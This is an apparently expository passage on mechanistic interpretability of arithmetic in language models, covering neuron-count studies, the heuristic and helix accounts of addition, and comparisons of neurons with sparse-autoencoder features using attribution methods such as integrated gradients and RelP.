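About 700 of the 4,587 neurons produced 80 percent of the whole set's direct effect on the logits, and 84 percent of these 700 came after layer 18. A neuron's direct effect is the part of its effect that reaches the logits without passing through any later attention or MLP layer. Researchers measure it by path patching, which copies an activation from another run but lets the change travel only along a chosen route, here straight to the logits.

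The 700 neurons may depend on the remaining 3,900 or so. Those have little direct effect, but the ranking used to select them included indirect effects as well, and many of them presumably prepare information that later layers use. If we ablated them, the 700 would receive different inputs and might no longer push towards the right answer, so we can't conclude that 700 neurons are enough for addition.

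### Twenty-eight neurons in a single layer

The lowest count comes from a test of one layer. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, an update of Llama-3-8B with layers of the same size. They used distributed alignment search, an optimisation method that looks for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carry a chosen quantity. To test the directions, they copied only the part of the stream that lies along them from one prompt into a second. If the directions carry the sum, the model should then answer the second prompt with the first prompt's sum. For addition, directions that passed this test nearly every time appeared just after the MLP in layer 18.

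Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons in that layer that write along these directions. If v is a neuron's output vector and Rv is the part of it that lies along the directions, the score is

ω = |Rv| / |v|.

A score of 1 means that the neuron's output lies entirely in the sum's directions. Addition has 16 of these directions and the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector would score about √(16/4,096), or 0.06. Only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4.

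They ran both tests on these 28 neurons, using zero ablation instead of mean ablation. Setting the 28 to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while setting the layer's other 14,308 neurons to zero reduced it only to 86 percent. So most of the layer's contribution to addition comes from 0.2 percent of its neurons, and the rest cannot replace them.

This result is compatible with the figure of 200 per layer. Feucht and colleagues left the other 31 layers intact, and those layers could make up for some of what layer 18 lost, whereas Nikankin and colleagues pruned 16 layers at once, so errors could accumulate from one layer to the next. Keeping only the 28 neurons also caused a nine-point loss, mostly on problems in which both operands were large, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold of 0.4 excluded some neurons that matter for those problems.

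Which 28 neurons are picked depends partly on the method. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports that ranking neurons by gradient-based attribution on 256 addition prompts recovers 17 of the 28. Feucht and colleagues had found that the model reuses its addition neurons for questions about times and dates, such as which month comes six months after August. The ranking recovered a larger share of the neurons for these questions, with 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays.

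Some disagreement is expected because the two methods measure different things. The score ω depends only on the direction a neuron writes in, so a rarely active neuron can score highly. Attribution estimates how much a neuron affects the prediction on particular prompts, whatever direction it writes in. Both methods identify a small set of neurons as the most important, but the exact set depends on the method.

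### Do the four operators use the same neurons?

Nikankin and colleagues compared the sets of 3,200 neurons that they had selected for the four operators in Llama-3-8B. Their measure was intersection over union: the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The average over pairs of operators was 54 percent. This sounds like little more than half, but it understates how much two sets have in common. If two sets of 3,200 share s neurons, their union contains 6,400 − s, so

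s / (6,400 − s) = 0.54,

which gives s ≈ 2,240. Any two operators therefore share about 70 percent of their neurons. Two random selections of 200 per layer would share about 45 neurons in total, or 1.4 percent.

The paper emphasizes the differences more than the overlap and states that roughly 45 percent of each operator's important neurons are unique to it. That figure seems to be 100 percent minus the intersection over union, which is the share of two operators' combined important neurons that only one of them uses. About 30 percent of one operator's important neurons are missing from another's set, and the share that no other operator uses can only be smaller. The differences are still large enough to justify a separate circuit for each operator. Addition and subtraction overlap slightly more than most pairs, as do multiplication and division, but the overlap ranges only from 52.3 to 55.8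 percent.

### Symbols, code and word problems

These experiments on the four operators all used bare symbols such as "226 − 68 =". Naganna and colleagues asked whether models use the same neurons when the problem is written as Python code or as a short story. They tested Llama-3-8B and two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. Format affected accuracy. On the 2,520 multiplication problems in their range, Llama-3-8B answered 97 percent correctly as code, 75 percent as symbols and 65 percent as short stories.

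For each format and operator, the experiment used 200 prompts that the model solved, half for ranking neurons and half for testing. Attribution patching produced a shortlist of 2,000 neurons per layer. Exact activation patching then reranked the shortlist, and the top 200 neurons formed the final list. The shared neurons are those on the final lists for all three formats.

In Llama-3-8B, Naganna and colleagues found 784 shared neurons for addition, 803 for subtraction, 733 for multiplication and 768 for division. That averages just under 50 per layer, or about a quarter of each list. Three random lists of 200 neurons per layer would be expected to have less than one neuron in common over all 16 layers. The smaller models had fewer shared neurons, with 573 to 661 in the 3B model and 267 to 372 in the 1B model.

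Naganna and colleagues also varied the length of the lists. The overlap, as a share of all the neurons on any of the three lists, was highest at 50 to 100 neurons per layer and then declined, whereas random lists would overlap more as they grew. They suggest that the highest-ranked neurons are used for every format, while lower-ranked neurons are more specific to one.

From layer 16 on, the keep-only test mean-ablated every MLP neuron outside the shared set. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to the intact model's at about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. For multiplication and division, it improved more gradually. These neuron counts seem to refer to the length of each format's list. If so, the test kept far fewer neurons, since lists of 200 have only about 50 per layer in common.

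The knockout test supported the same conclusion. Removing the shared neurons quickly lowered faithfulness, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. In the keep-only test, the shared set also did better than random sets of the same size for every operator and format. The paper plots both comparisons as curves but does not give the differences as numbers. Random sets are only the minimum control. Naganna and colleagues left all the attention heads working, while Nikankin and colleagues ablated most of them, so faithfulness scores from the two studies are not directly comparable.

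In a third experiment, Naganna and colleagues collected problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons at the final position from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. For division, it corrected about 90 percent when the activations came from word problems, but the results varied more when they came from code. Copying activations from the same number of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

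Naganna and colleagues infer that the failures come from the wrong activations in a shared circuit rather than from the use of a different circuit. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the copied activations come from a run in which the model had already computed the answer to the same problem. Copying them may simply supply the answer, which would correct the failure whatever its cause. The experiment does show that a few dozen neurons per layer carry enough information to override a wrong answer, even when the rest of the model is intact and still contributing to that answer.

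### How much the counts establish

Nikankin and colleagues write that 200 neurons per layer are enough to compute the prompts correctly, but their faithfulness score doesn't measure how many answers are correct. It is based on the correct answer's logit divided by the largest logit. If this ratio averages 0.97 over 100 prompts, the model could have 90 right, with a ratio of 1 on those and 0.7 on the other ten, or none right, with a ratio of 0.97 on every prompt.

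The studies that measured accuracy found a noticeable loss. GPT-J completed 80 percent of the prompts with 1 percent of its neurons. Llama-3.1-8B lost nine points when a single layer was pruned, though with a much smaller set of neurons and a harsher ablation. These results make it safer to say that about 1 percent of the neurons preserves most of the performance rather than all of it, but they don't show that the circuit in Llama-3-8B gets many answers wrong.

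The choice of prompts also narrows the claim. Nikankin and colleagues keep only the prompts that a model answers correctly, which removes 3 percent of the additions for Llama-3-8B but 77 percent for GPT-J. They also require each answer to be a single token, which excludes negative answers in all four models, answers above 1,000 in the Llama models and answers above 520 in the other two. This limit is especially tight for multiplication, because most products of two three-digit numbers are far too large.

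Some models have no multi-digit tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention Gemma-2-9B, which splits every number into digits and so needs some extra way to combine them. Such a model also has to produce a multi-digit answer one digit at a time. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis might give different results for such models. None of these neuron counts measures how many neurons a model needs to carry a digit from one step to the next.

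3,200 neurons are few only in comparison with the whole model. Operands from 0 to 300 give 90,601 addition problems and 601 possible answers. The circuit has about one neuron for every 28 problems, too few for each problem to have its own, but more than five for every answer. Each neuron in Llama-3-8B also has 12,288 weights, 4,096 in each of its two input vectors and 4,096 in its output vector, so the circuit has about 39 million weights in total. A set that large could hold a compact general procedure for addition, a big collection of partial rules, or a mixture of both.

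## What do the retained arithmetic neurons compute?

Researchers have proposed two main answers. Nikankin and colleagues describe the neurons as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules that each favour some answers over others. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe them as parts of one procedure that adds numbers by rotating them like the hand of a clock. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so these are partly different explanations of the same models.

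### A bag of heuristics

Interpreting a neuron requires finding the pattern it detects and what its output vector contributes. To find the pattern, Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation as a heat map, with one operand on each axis. To find the contribution, they used the logit lens, which converts a vector directly into logits, skipping any later layers, to show which tokens the vector promotes.

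The correct answer to the prompt "226 − 68 =" is 158. Neuron 12,439 in layer 24 of Llama-3-8B is strongly active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and its output raises the logits of the numbers in that range. It cannot separate 158 from 159 by itself, but other neurons raise the logits of other sets of numbers that include 158. For example, one might raise the logits of even numbers, another those of numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and a third those of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. If these three and the range neuron each add 1 to the logit of every number in their set, 158 gains 4 and no other number gains more than 3. The model then answers correctly, although each neuron only narrows the answer to a set of numbers.

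Nikankin and colleagues call neurons of this kind direct heuristics. Their activation depends on both operands, and their output favours the matching answers. Indirect heuristics respond to one operand at a time. For example, neuron 10,226 in layer 16 is active in addition when an operand is small, but the numbers its output favours most (922, 169, 322 and so on) have no obvious connection to small operands. Its output probably matters because later layers use it. Neurons in the first MLP layer also respond to properties of single numbers, such as being greater than 100 or ending in 8.

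### Sorting the neurons into types

After looking through many heat maps, Nikankin and colleagues defined five types of heuristic:

| Type | The neuron responds when | Example from Llama-3-8B | Numbers it favours most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the answer lies in an interval | Sums from 240 to 270 | 254, 255, 253 |
| Modulo | An operand or the answer leaves a certain remainder | Differences divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288 |
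| Digit pattern | An operand or the answer has certain digits in certain places | Sums with 6 as the tens digit | 164, 163, 464 |
| Identical operands | The two operands are equal | Subtracting a number from itself | 0 |
| Multiple results (division only) | The answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers | Quotients of 1, 2, 7 or 8 | 8, 446, 770 |

An algorithm then compared every neuron with every heuristic. If k prompts fit the heuristic, the algorithm takes the k prompts on which the neuron is most active and computes

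score = (number of those prompts that fit the heuristic) / k.

For direct heuristics, the matching method first multiplies the neuron's activation on each prompt by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the right answer. A score of at least 0.6 counts as a match, and a neuron can match several heuristics. For each operator, 91 percent of the 3,200 top neurons in Llama-3-8B matched at least one heuristic. The researchers could not identify a pattern in the rest.

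The figure of 91 percent is less impressive than it looks, because a neuron has to match only one heuristic from a long list, and some are easy to match. About half of all prompts have an even first operand, so a neuron that ignores parity would score about 0.5 on that heuristic, and a weak preference is enough to reach the threshold of 0.6. The threshold is much stricter for answers divisible by 8, where the chance score is about 0.125. The modulo type alone contains 249 heuristics, covering 83 remainders for each operand and for the answer. Nikankin and colleagues chose the threshold by estimating the false matches and misses by hand, and they acknowledge that the types reflect what people find recognisable.

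The labels seem stable across formats. Naganna and colleagues applied the same procedure to the neurons shared by symbols, code and word problems, and found that these neurons generally belong to the same types in all three.

### Removing the heuristics

A neuron might match a heuristic without contributing to the answer, so Nikankin and colleagues ran two knockout tests. In the first, they zeroed every neuron that matched one heuristic and measured accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the heuristic and 100 that did not. On average, accuracy on the fitting prompts fell by 29 percentage points from 95 percent, and it usually fell less on the others. They say many answers stayed correct because some neurons respond to only some of the prompts that fit their heuristic, and because each prompt also fits several other heuristics, whose neurons still promote the right answer.

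In the second test, Nikankin and colleagues listed the heuristics that fit each problem's operands and answer, then zeroed the neurons that best matched those heuristics. This lowered accuracy much more than zeroing the same number of arithmetic neurons tied to heuristics that did not fit. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing 25 matched neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

These tests show that the labels predict which neurons a problem depends on. They are weaker evidence that the neurons work as independent rules. A neuron that does not fit a problem is probably nearly inactive on it, so setting it to zero changes very little. We would expect the same result from any mechanism in which different neurons are active on different problems.

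Nikankin and colleagues also asked why the model sometimes fails. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the problems the model got wrong fit more heuristic neurons than those it got right, whereas fewer would be expected if the model lacked rules for them. But the neurons together gave slightly less support to the right answer on the problems it got wrong, which suggests that the rules were present but their effect was too weak.

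The mechanism seems to develop gradually. In versions of Pythia-6.9B saved between training steps 23,000 and 143,000, the neurons that would remain in the final bag already accounted for 79 percent of the heuristics' contribution on average. Removing matched neurons was very damaging at every stage, so Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the heuristics had replaced some earlier method.

### Changing one digit of the answer

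In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama-3-8B give particular wrong answers, which is harder than damaging its arithmetic. They took the 320 neurons with the largest patching effects on addition, a tenth as many as Nikankin and colleagues kept. Setting them to zero cut accuracy from 92 to 0.3 percent, while zeroing 320 random neurons had no effect.

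When Du and colleagues considered only rules about a digit of the answer, such as "the last digit is 6", the matching procedure could label just 66 of the 320 neurons. Although most of the neurons matched no digit rule individually, a linear classifier trained on the activations of all 320 identified the digit in each place with more than 90 percent accuracy.

The classifier's weights also rank the neurons by their importance for each digit. To turn 136 into a number ending in 7, Du and colleagues set the top 50 neurons for a final 6 to zero and set the top 50 for a final 7 to their average on problems whose answers end in 7. These changes worked 81.4 percent of the time for the last digit and 68.1 percent for the tens digit, but only 39 percent for the hundreds digit, even with 100 neurons. The last digit was also harder to change in other models. The changes worked 49 percent of the time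 in Llama-3.2-3B and 42 percent in Llama-3-70B.

The same method corrected 213 of 388 additions in which Llama-3-8B got the last digit wrong. This is stronger causal evidence than a knockout, because general damage to the model would not produce the intended digit so often. It is not a practical way to fix mistakes, since it requires knowing the right digit first.

### Numbers on a helix

The rival account began with small transformers trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that one such network learned to place each number at an angle on a circle and add two numbers by adding their angles. One circle is imprecise because neighbouring numbers have similar angles, so the network uses several circles with different periods.

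Kantamneni and Tegmark found a similar arrangement in general-purpose models. They took GPT-J's residual stream after its first layer for each number from 0 to 360 and looked for regular patterns. The vectors repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and for numbers below 100 they also moved steadily along a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because the data suggested it and partly because people write numbers in base 10. They modelled the vector for a number a as

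helix(a) = C × B(a),

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

B(a) has nine entries, and C is a fitted matrix that turns them into a vector in the residual stream. The numbers follow four circles at once, one for each period. With a single period, they would lie on an ordinary helix, circling while moving forward.

To test whether the model uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the fitted vector into a run on a different problem. Patching the real vector raised the right answer's logit by up to 8.34. The helix raised it by up to 7.21, the nine directions along which the vectors vary most by up to 6.13, and a polynomial by up to 3.09. The helix therefore keeps most of the information the model uses for addition. It did less well on some other tasks, such as dividing by 5 or multiplying by 1.5, so the model probably represents more about a number than the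 helix captures.

Here is how the circles add 27 and 38. On the circle with period 10, 27 is at 252 degrees and 38 is at 288. These add up to 540 degrees, which is the same as 180, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2 and 136.8, and their sum of 234 degrees is the position of 65. To choose an answer, the model could score each candidate c by how close it is to the sum on every circle:

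score(c) = Σ cos(2π(c − 65)/T), summed over T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 66 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The circle with period 100 barely separates 65 from 66, but the one with period 2 separates them completely. None of the circles separates 65 from 165, so the model needs the linear part of the helix or something else to tell them apart. Apart from numbers 100 away, the numbers hardest to distinguish from the right answer are 10 away. GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46 percent are 10 too low and 28 percent are 10 too high. Failing to carry could also make an answer 10 too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such errors were not significantly more common when the last digits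 required a carry.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that adding with a straight-line code instead of a circular one would require the line to be extremely precise. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors with an R² of 0.997 and used positions along it to add. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20 percent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 percent of the time.

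The steering results of Du and colleagues also suggest a circle. Changing the last digit to a neighbouring digit succeeded 96 percent of the time on average, while changing it by 5 succeeded 62 percent of the time. Changing 9 to 0, which are neighbours on a circle, succeeded 99.4 percent of the time. But a straight line could also produce that last result if the model moved from 139 to 140. Du and colleagues mention the helix as a possible explanation but did not test it.

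### How GPT-J's neurons use the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark call their account the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two operands to the final position. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits.

To see whether individual neurons fit this account, they studied the 1 percent of neurons from their keep-only test. They modelled each neuron's input before the nonlinearity as a weighted sum of a, b, a + b, and cosine waves in those three quantities, using the four periods of the helix. Each neuron's fit has 27 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the 10,000 problems. They then replaced the neurons' real inputs with the fitted ones and mean-ablated all the other neurons. The model kept about 75 percent of the accuracy it had with the real inputs. The neurons also tend to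 affect the answer logits at the same period they respond to. For instance, a neuron whose activation rises and falls every 10 numbers usually raises the logits of answers spaced 10 apart.

The main gap in this account is the addition itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that some layers receive the helices for a and b and that later layers contain the helix for a + b, but they could not isolate how the model gets from one to the other. They suspect that it uses identities such as

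cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b).

Other methods are possible, and small transformers use at least one, the Pizza algorithm. The evidence is also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum explains less of the model's behaviour. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama's gated MLPs may allow additional methods, and that the Clock may be one of several that work together.

### Twenty-eight neurons that add hours and months

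Feucht and colleagues examined how the 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B also help to answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model's vectors for the twelve months form a circle. But at the position where the model does the calculation, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the resulting month until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. This suggests that the model does not find the answer by moving six steps around the circle.

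To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying the directions that carry the result from the August question into an unrelated addition problem. The model then tended to answer 14, and sometimes 114, as expected if its code does not distinguish numbers 100 apart. In more than 60 percent of all such tests with months, the model gave either the predicted sum or that sum plus 100. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer February.

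The knockout and keep-only results for layer 18 are similar across the four tasks:

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons kept in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% | 0.5% |

The figures for weekdays, months and hours cover questions that count forward by no more than one full cycle. When the 28 neurons are set to zero, the model still does much better than chance, so it must have other ways to reach some of the answers.

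The neurons fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. As the sum increases, a neuron's activation rises and falls with the period of its group, and its output vector points along the directions that represent the sum at that period. The group with period 5 has six neurons. Each neuron's output vector has a fixed direction, and its activation determines how much it adds in that direction or the opposite one. The six outputs add up to a vector whose angle gives the sum's remainder when divided by 5. The group with period 2 has only two neurons, one for odd sums and one for even sums. When Feucht and colleagues set just those two to zero, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

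These neurons may also help fill the gap in the Clock account, because the identity for cos(a + b) requires multiplication and a gated neuron multiplies two projections of its input. In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons take the starting time mainly from one projection and the number of hours to add mainly from the other. The gate of neuron 8,887, for instance, responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, while its other projection responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1. In plain addition, however, all 28 neurons mix the two operands in both projections, so this separation cannot be the whole explanation.

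The weekday results are less consistent. One experiment made sense only if the model counts Monday as 5, while another made most sense if it counts Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. When Feucht and colleagues tried to change answers by adjusting only the periodic directions, they had to amplify them tenfold. They studied one model and only questions that count forward, and did not work out how the model turns 14 into February.

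*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* provides some independent support for the location. It searched ordinary text for groups of neurons that matter together, without specifying a task in advance, and found a group of eight addition neurons in layers 18 and 19 of the same model.

### Do the accounts conflict?

Some neurons fit both descriptions. In the table of heuristic types, the neuron for sums with 6 as the tens digit favours 164, 163 and 464, followed by 363 and 63. Nikankin and colleagues call this a digit pattern, but a neuron that favours numbers ending in 63 or 64 also follows a wave with period 100.

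The matching procedure would label a perfect Clock neuron as a heuristic. Suppose a neuron's activation is cos(2π(s − 2)/5), where s is the sum, and its output favours the same sums. Its activation is 1 when s leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5, 0.31 for a remainder of 1 or 3, and −0.81 for 0 or 4. The prompts with the highest activation are exactly those with a remainder of 2, so the neuron gets a perfect score for that modulo heuristic. The score ignores the smooth variation among the other prompts, which the Clock account depends on. The high share of neurons that match a heuristic is therefore not evidence against the Clock account.

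Other neurons fit the heuristic account better. The neuron for sums from 240 to 270 favours ten numbers, all in the 250s, whereas a neuron with period 100 would also favour 154 and 354. In multiplication, a neuron in layer 30 of Llama-3-8B favours multiples of 13, a period that the helix does not include. Kantamneni and Tegmark also point out that some neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in this model look unlike those in GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism.

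It is still disputed whether the model has a general procedure. The reuse of the same neurons for months and hours suggests that it does, at least for small sums, since memorised facts about numerals would not obviously extend to months or hours. But a robust procedure should work equally well for all operands, and these models make more mistakes when the operands are large. A model can also have both a general procedure and heuristics, as *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes for a related task. It found that heuristics predicted models' behaviour better than the alternatives it tested, but it treats this as a comparison of simplified descriptions, which does not rule out exact computation.

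Both accounts are compatible with a small number of important neurons, but they differ in how much a single neuron represents. In the bag of heuristics, we can interpret each neuron by itself, for example as one that promotes answers between 150 and 180. In the group with period 5, the remainder depends on the combined output of six neurons. Hinton and colleagues described a similar scheme in 1986, in which a feature's location depends on which overlapping zones are active together. The six neurons write their combined output into a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, along directions that need not line up with any single coordinate. Addition can therefore depend heavily on 28 neurons in one layer even though the sum is a pattern spread over the whole stream.

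## Are neurons as sparse a unit as learned features?

If a model represents a quantity, such as the sum of two numbers, as a pattern over many neurons, a circuit built from single neurons may look much larger than it is, because one pattern counts as thousands of small contributions. Many interpretability researchers therefore stopped using neurons and looked for other directions in the model's activations, ideally each representing one concept, to build circuits from. At first the evidence favoured this approach, because the new circuits were far smaller than those made of neurons.

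### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on activations from one place in a model, such as the output of an MLP layer. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ, which is never negative, is the strength of that feature on the current input. The term b is the same for every input, and ε is the error, the part of x that the SAE fails to reproduce. Training penalises large errors and the use of many features, so the SAE learns to describe each vector with a few features from a large set.

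Suppose a model marks a plural subject with the direction (0.6, 0.8) over two coordinates. At strength 5, the coordinates are 3 and 4, and a circuit made of coordinates must include both. A circuit made of SAE features needs only one feature, and this would still be true if the direction covered 4,000 coordinates.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, compared the two units on subject-verb agreement. Their four tasks have become a standard benchmark:

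| Task | Prompt | Verb | Changed prompt | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

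In the last two tasks, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, so a model that relied on the nearest noun would often be wrong.

Marks and colleagues ran keep-only tests with mean ablation on Pythia-70M, a very small model, and on Gemma-2-2B. In Pythia-70M, about 100 features accounted for most of the performance, whereas it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 500 features and 50,000 neurons. In knockout tests, ablating a few features destroyed performance, but the same damage required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B. Crowdworkers rated Pythia-70M's features as much easier to interpret than its neurons.

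The set-up helped the features by letting their circuits include an SAE's error ε, a whole vector, as a single node. Marks and colleagues call the resulting comparison with neurons unfair and also report results without the errors. Removing the errors of the MLP and attention SAEs did limited harm, but removing those of the residual-stream SAEs severely disrupted the model.

Second, they used "neuron" for any coordinate of the model's internal vectors, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. For an MLP layer, they counted the coordinates of the output m, after the down-projection, not the hidden activations hₙ.

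### Counting before the down-projection

Arora and colleagues repeated the benchmark on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using the procedure described earlier, and counted the hidden activations. For comparison, they also built circuits from MLP outputs, attention outputs, the residual stream, and the features of publicly available SAEs. These SAEs have eight times as many features as their input vectors have coordinates.

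With Marks and colleagues' ranking method, circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, even though Llama 3.1 8B has 3.5 times as many hidden activations as MLP output coordinates.

The gap can arise even when the signal is the same. Suppose that one neuron in a layer carries the subject's number, and that its output vector spreads this signal evenly over all 4,096 output coordinates. Keeping that neuron preserves the whole signal, but if we keep output coordinates instead, we need 2,048 of them to recover half.

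Arora and colleagues explain the gap by the privileged basis described earlier, which hidden activations have but output coordinates don't. The attribution scores fit this explanation. Scores for hidden activations were more spread out and had more outliers, so a short list of the highest-ranked activations captured more of the total effect. The highest-scoring activations were also distributed fairly evenly across the model's layers, whereas the top MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two.

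### Integrated gradients and RelP

Even with the right coordinates, neurons were still somewhat less sparse than SAE features. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by changing how they ranked the units. Their first method, integrated gradients, scores a neuron by

IG = (h − h′) × (1/K) × Σ ∂m/∂h, summed over i = 1, …, K,

where the i-th gradient is the one at activation h′ + (i/K)(h − h′). Here h and h′ are the neuron's activations on the original and the changed prompt, and m is again the score. A positive result now means that the neuron supports the original answer. Ordinary attribution patching uses only the gradient at h, while integrated gradients averages over K points on the way from h′ to h.

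Averaging the gradients helps when the response is flat near h. Suppose m rises with h until h reaches 1 and then stays constant, with h = 4 and h′ = 0. The true effect is 1, but the gradient at 4 is zero, so attribution patching gives zero. With K = 10, the method computes the gradient at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and so on to 4. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other eight, so the score is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. This is much closer to the true effect, though still inexact, and it takes ten backward passes.

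RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. Its formula is

RelP = (h − h′) × ∂m̃/∂h,

where m̃ is the score of a replacement model. For each prompt, the replacement model produces the same output as the original, but it treats parts of the nonlinear operations as constants when it computes gradients:

| Operation | What it does | What RelP changes |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | Divides the residual stream by its overall size | Treats the divisor as constant |
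| SiLU | Multiplies x by a factor σ(x) between 0 and 1 | Treats the factor as constant |
| Attention | Adds up vectors from different positions, using weights | Treats the weights as constant |
| Gating | Multiplies two projections of the same input | Halves the gradient |

The purpose is to conserve credit. If a function is linear, multiplying each input by its gradient gives credits that add up to the output. For 2x + 3y at x = 1 and y = 2, the credits are 2 and 6, and the output is 8. Nonlinear operations break this rule. Doubling the residual stream leaves RMSNorm's output almost unchanged, so the credits for its inputs sum to about zero, however important those inputs are. Treating RMSNorm's divisor as a constant makes the operation linear, so the credits add up again. In the flat example, a frozen multiplier would treat the response as h × 1/4, which gives the correct effect, 4 × 1/4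 = 1, in one step.

Gating has the opposite problem, because it doubles the credit. In the earlier example of a gated neuron, projections of 2 and −1.5 gave an activation of −2.64. With the SiLU factor held constant, each projection gets a credit of −2.64, for a total of −5.28. Halving the gradient brings the total back to −2.64. Without the halving, credit would double at every gated layer, and a path through ten of them would get 1,024 times the correct credit.

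Conservation makes the total correct, but it doesn't guarantee that each neuron gets the right share. A neuron that matters only because it changes which positions an attention head attends to gets no credit, since RelP holds the attention weights constant. But Arora and colleagues use the replacement model only for ranking and run the keep-only and knockout tests on the original model, so a bad ranking would lead to a worse circuit, not a falsely good score.

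Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared such estimates with exact activation patching on 100 prompts of the "John and Mary" kind. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's improvement over attribution patching was smaller for attention outputs. These results are for the combined effect of a layer's coordinates, so we can't infer from them how accurate RelP is for single neurons.

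Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on a benchmark of five tasks in which the units are whole attention heads and MLP layers. The average gap from perfect faithfulness, over all circuit sizes, was 0.08 for both RelP and the best version of attribution patching. RelP's advantage therefore depends on the model and the unit.

### Two hundred neurons for agreement

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement tasks, which made neurons about as sparse a unit as the features of SAEs on MLP outputs. For "The secretaries near the cars", there are about 2.3 million neurons if they are counted separately at each position, and 200 is less than 0.01 percent of them. The completeness result means that with those 200 ablated and all the other neurons working, the model did little better than with every neuron ablated, so the other neurons don't contain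 a second full copy of the mechanism.

Most of the improvement since Marks and colleagues seems to come from the choice of coordinates, because a better ranking was not enough by itself. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied RelP to the original benchmark on Pythia-70M, with neuron circuits modelled on those of Marks and colleagues, they still needed roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of the performance.

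Gated MLPs might also be part of the explanation. Arora and colleagues suggest that they let a model pack in more features while staying sparse, and Pythia-70M has plain MLPs. But the difference between models can't be the whole explanation, because Arora and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 2B, the larger of the two models that Marks and colleagues had used. Hidden activations again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than those from MLP outputs at similar faithfulness and completeness, and came close to SAE features. Making the SAEs about four times as wide did not change the comparison much. The results for Gemma 2 9B were similar. Arora and colleagues do not say how they ranked the neurons in the Gemma models, so this replication is clearer evidence for the effect of changing coordinates than for the effect of switching to RelP.

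In another experiment they ranked neurons without the changed prompts by setting h′ to zero in both formulas, which is useful when nobody knows the right comparison prompt. Hidden activations still needed considerably smaller circuits than the other units, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients. Both findings also held in this experiment when they used zero ablation instead of mean ablation.

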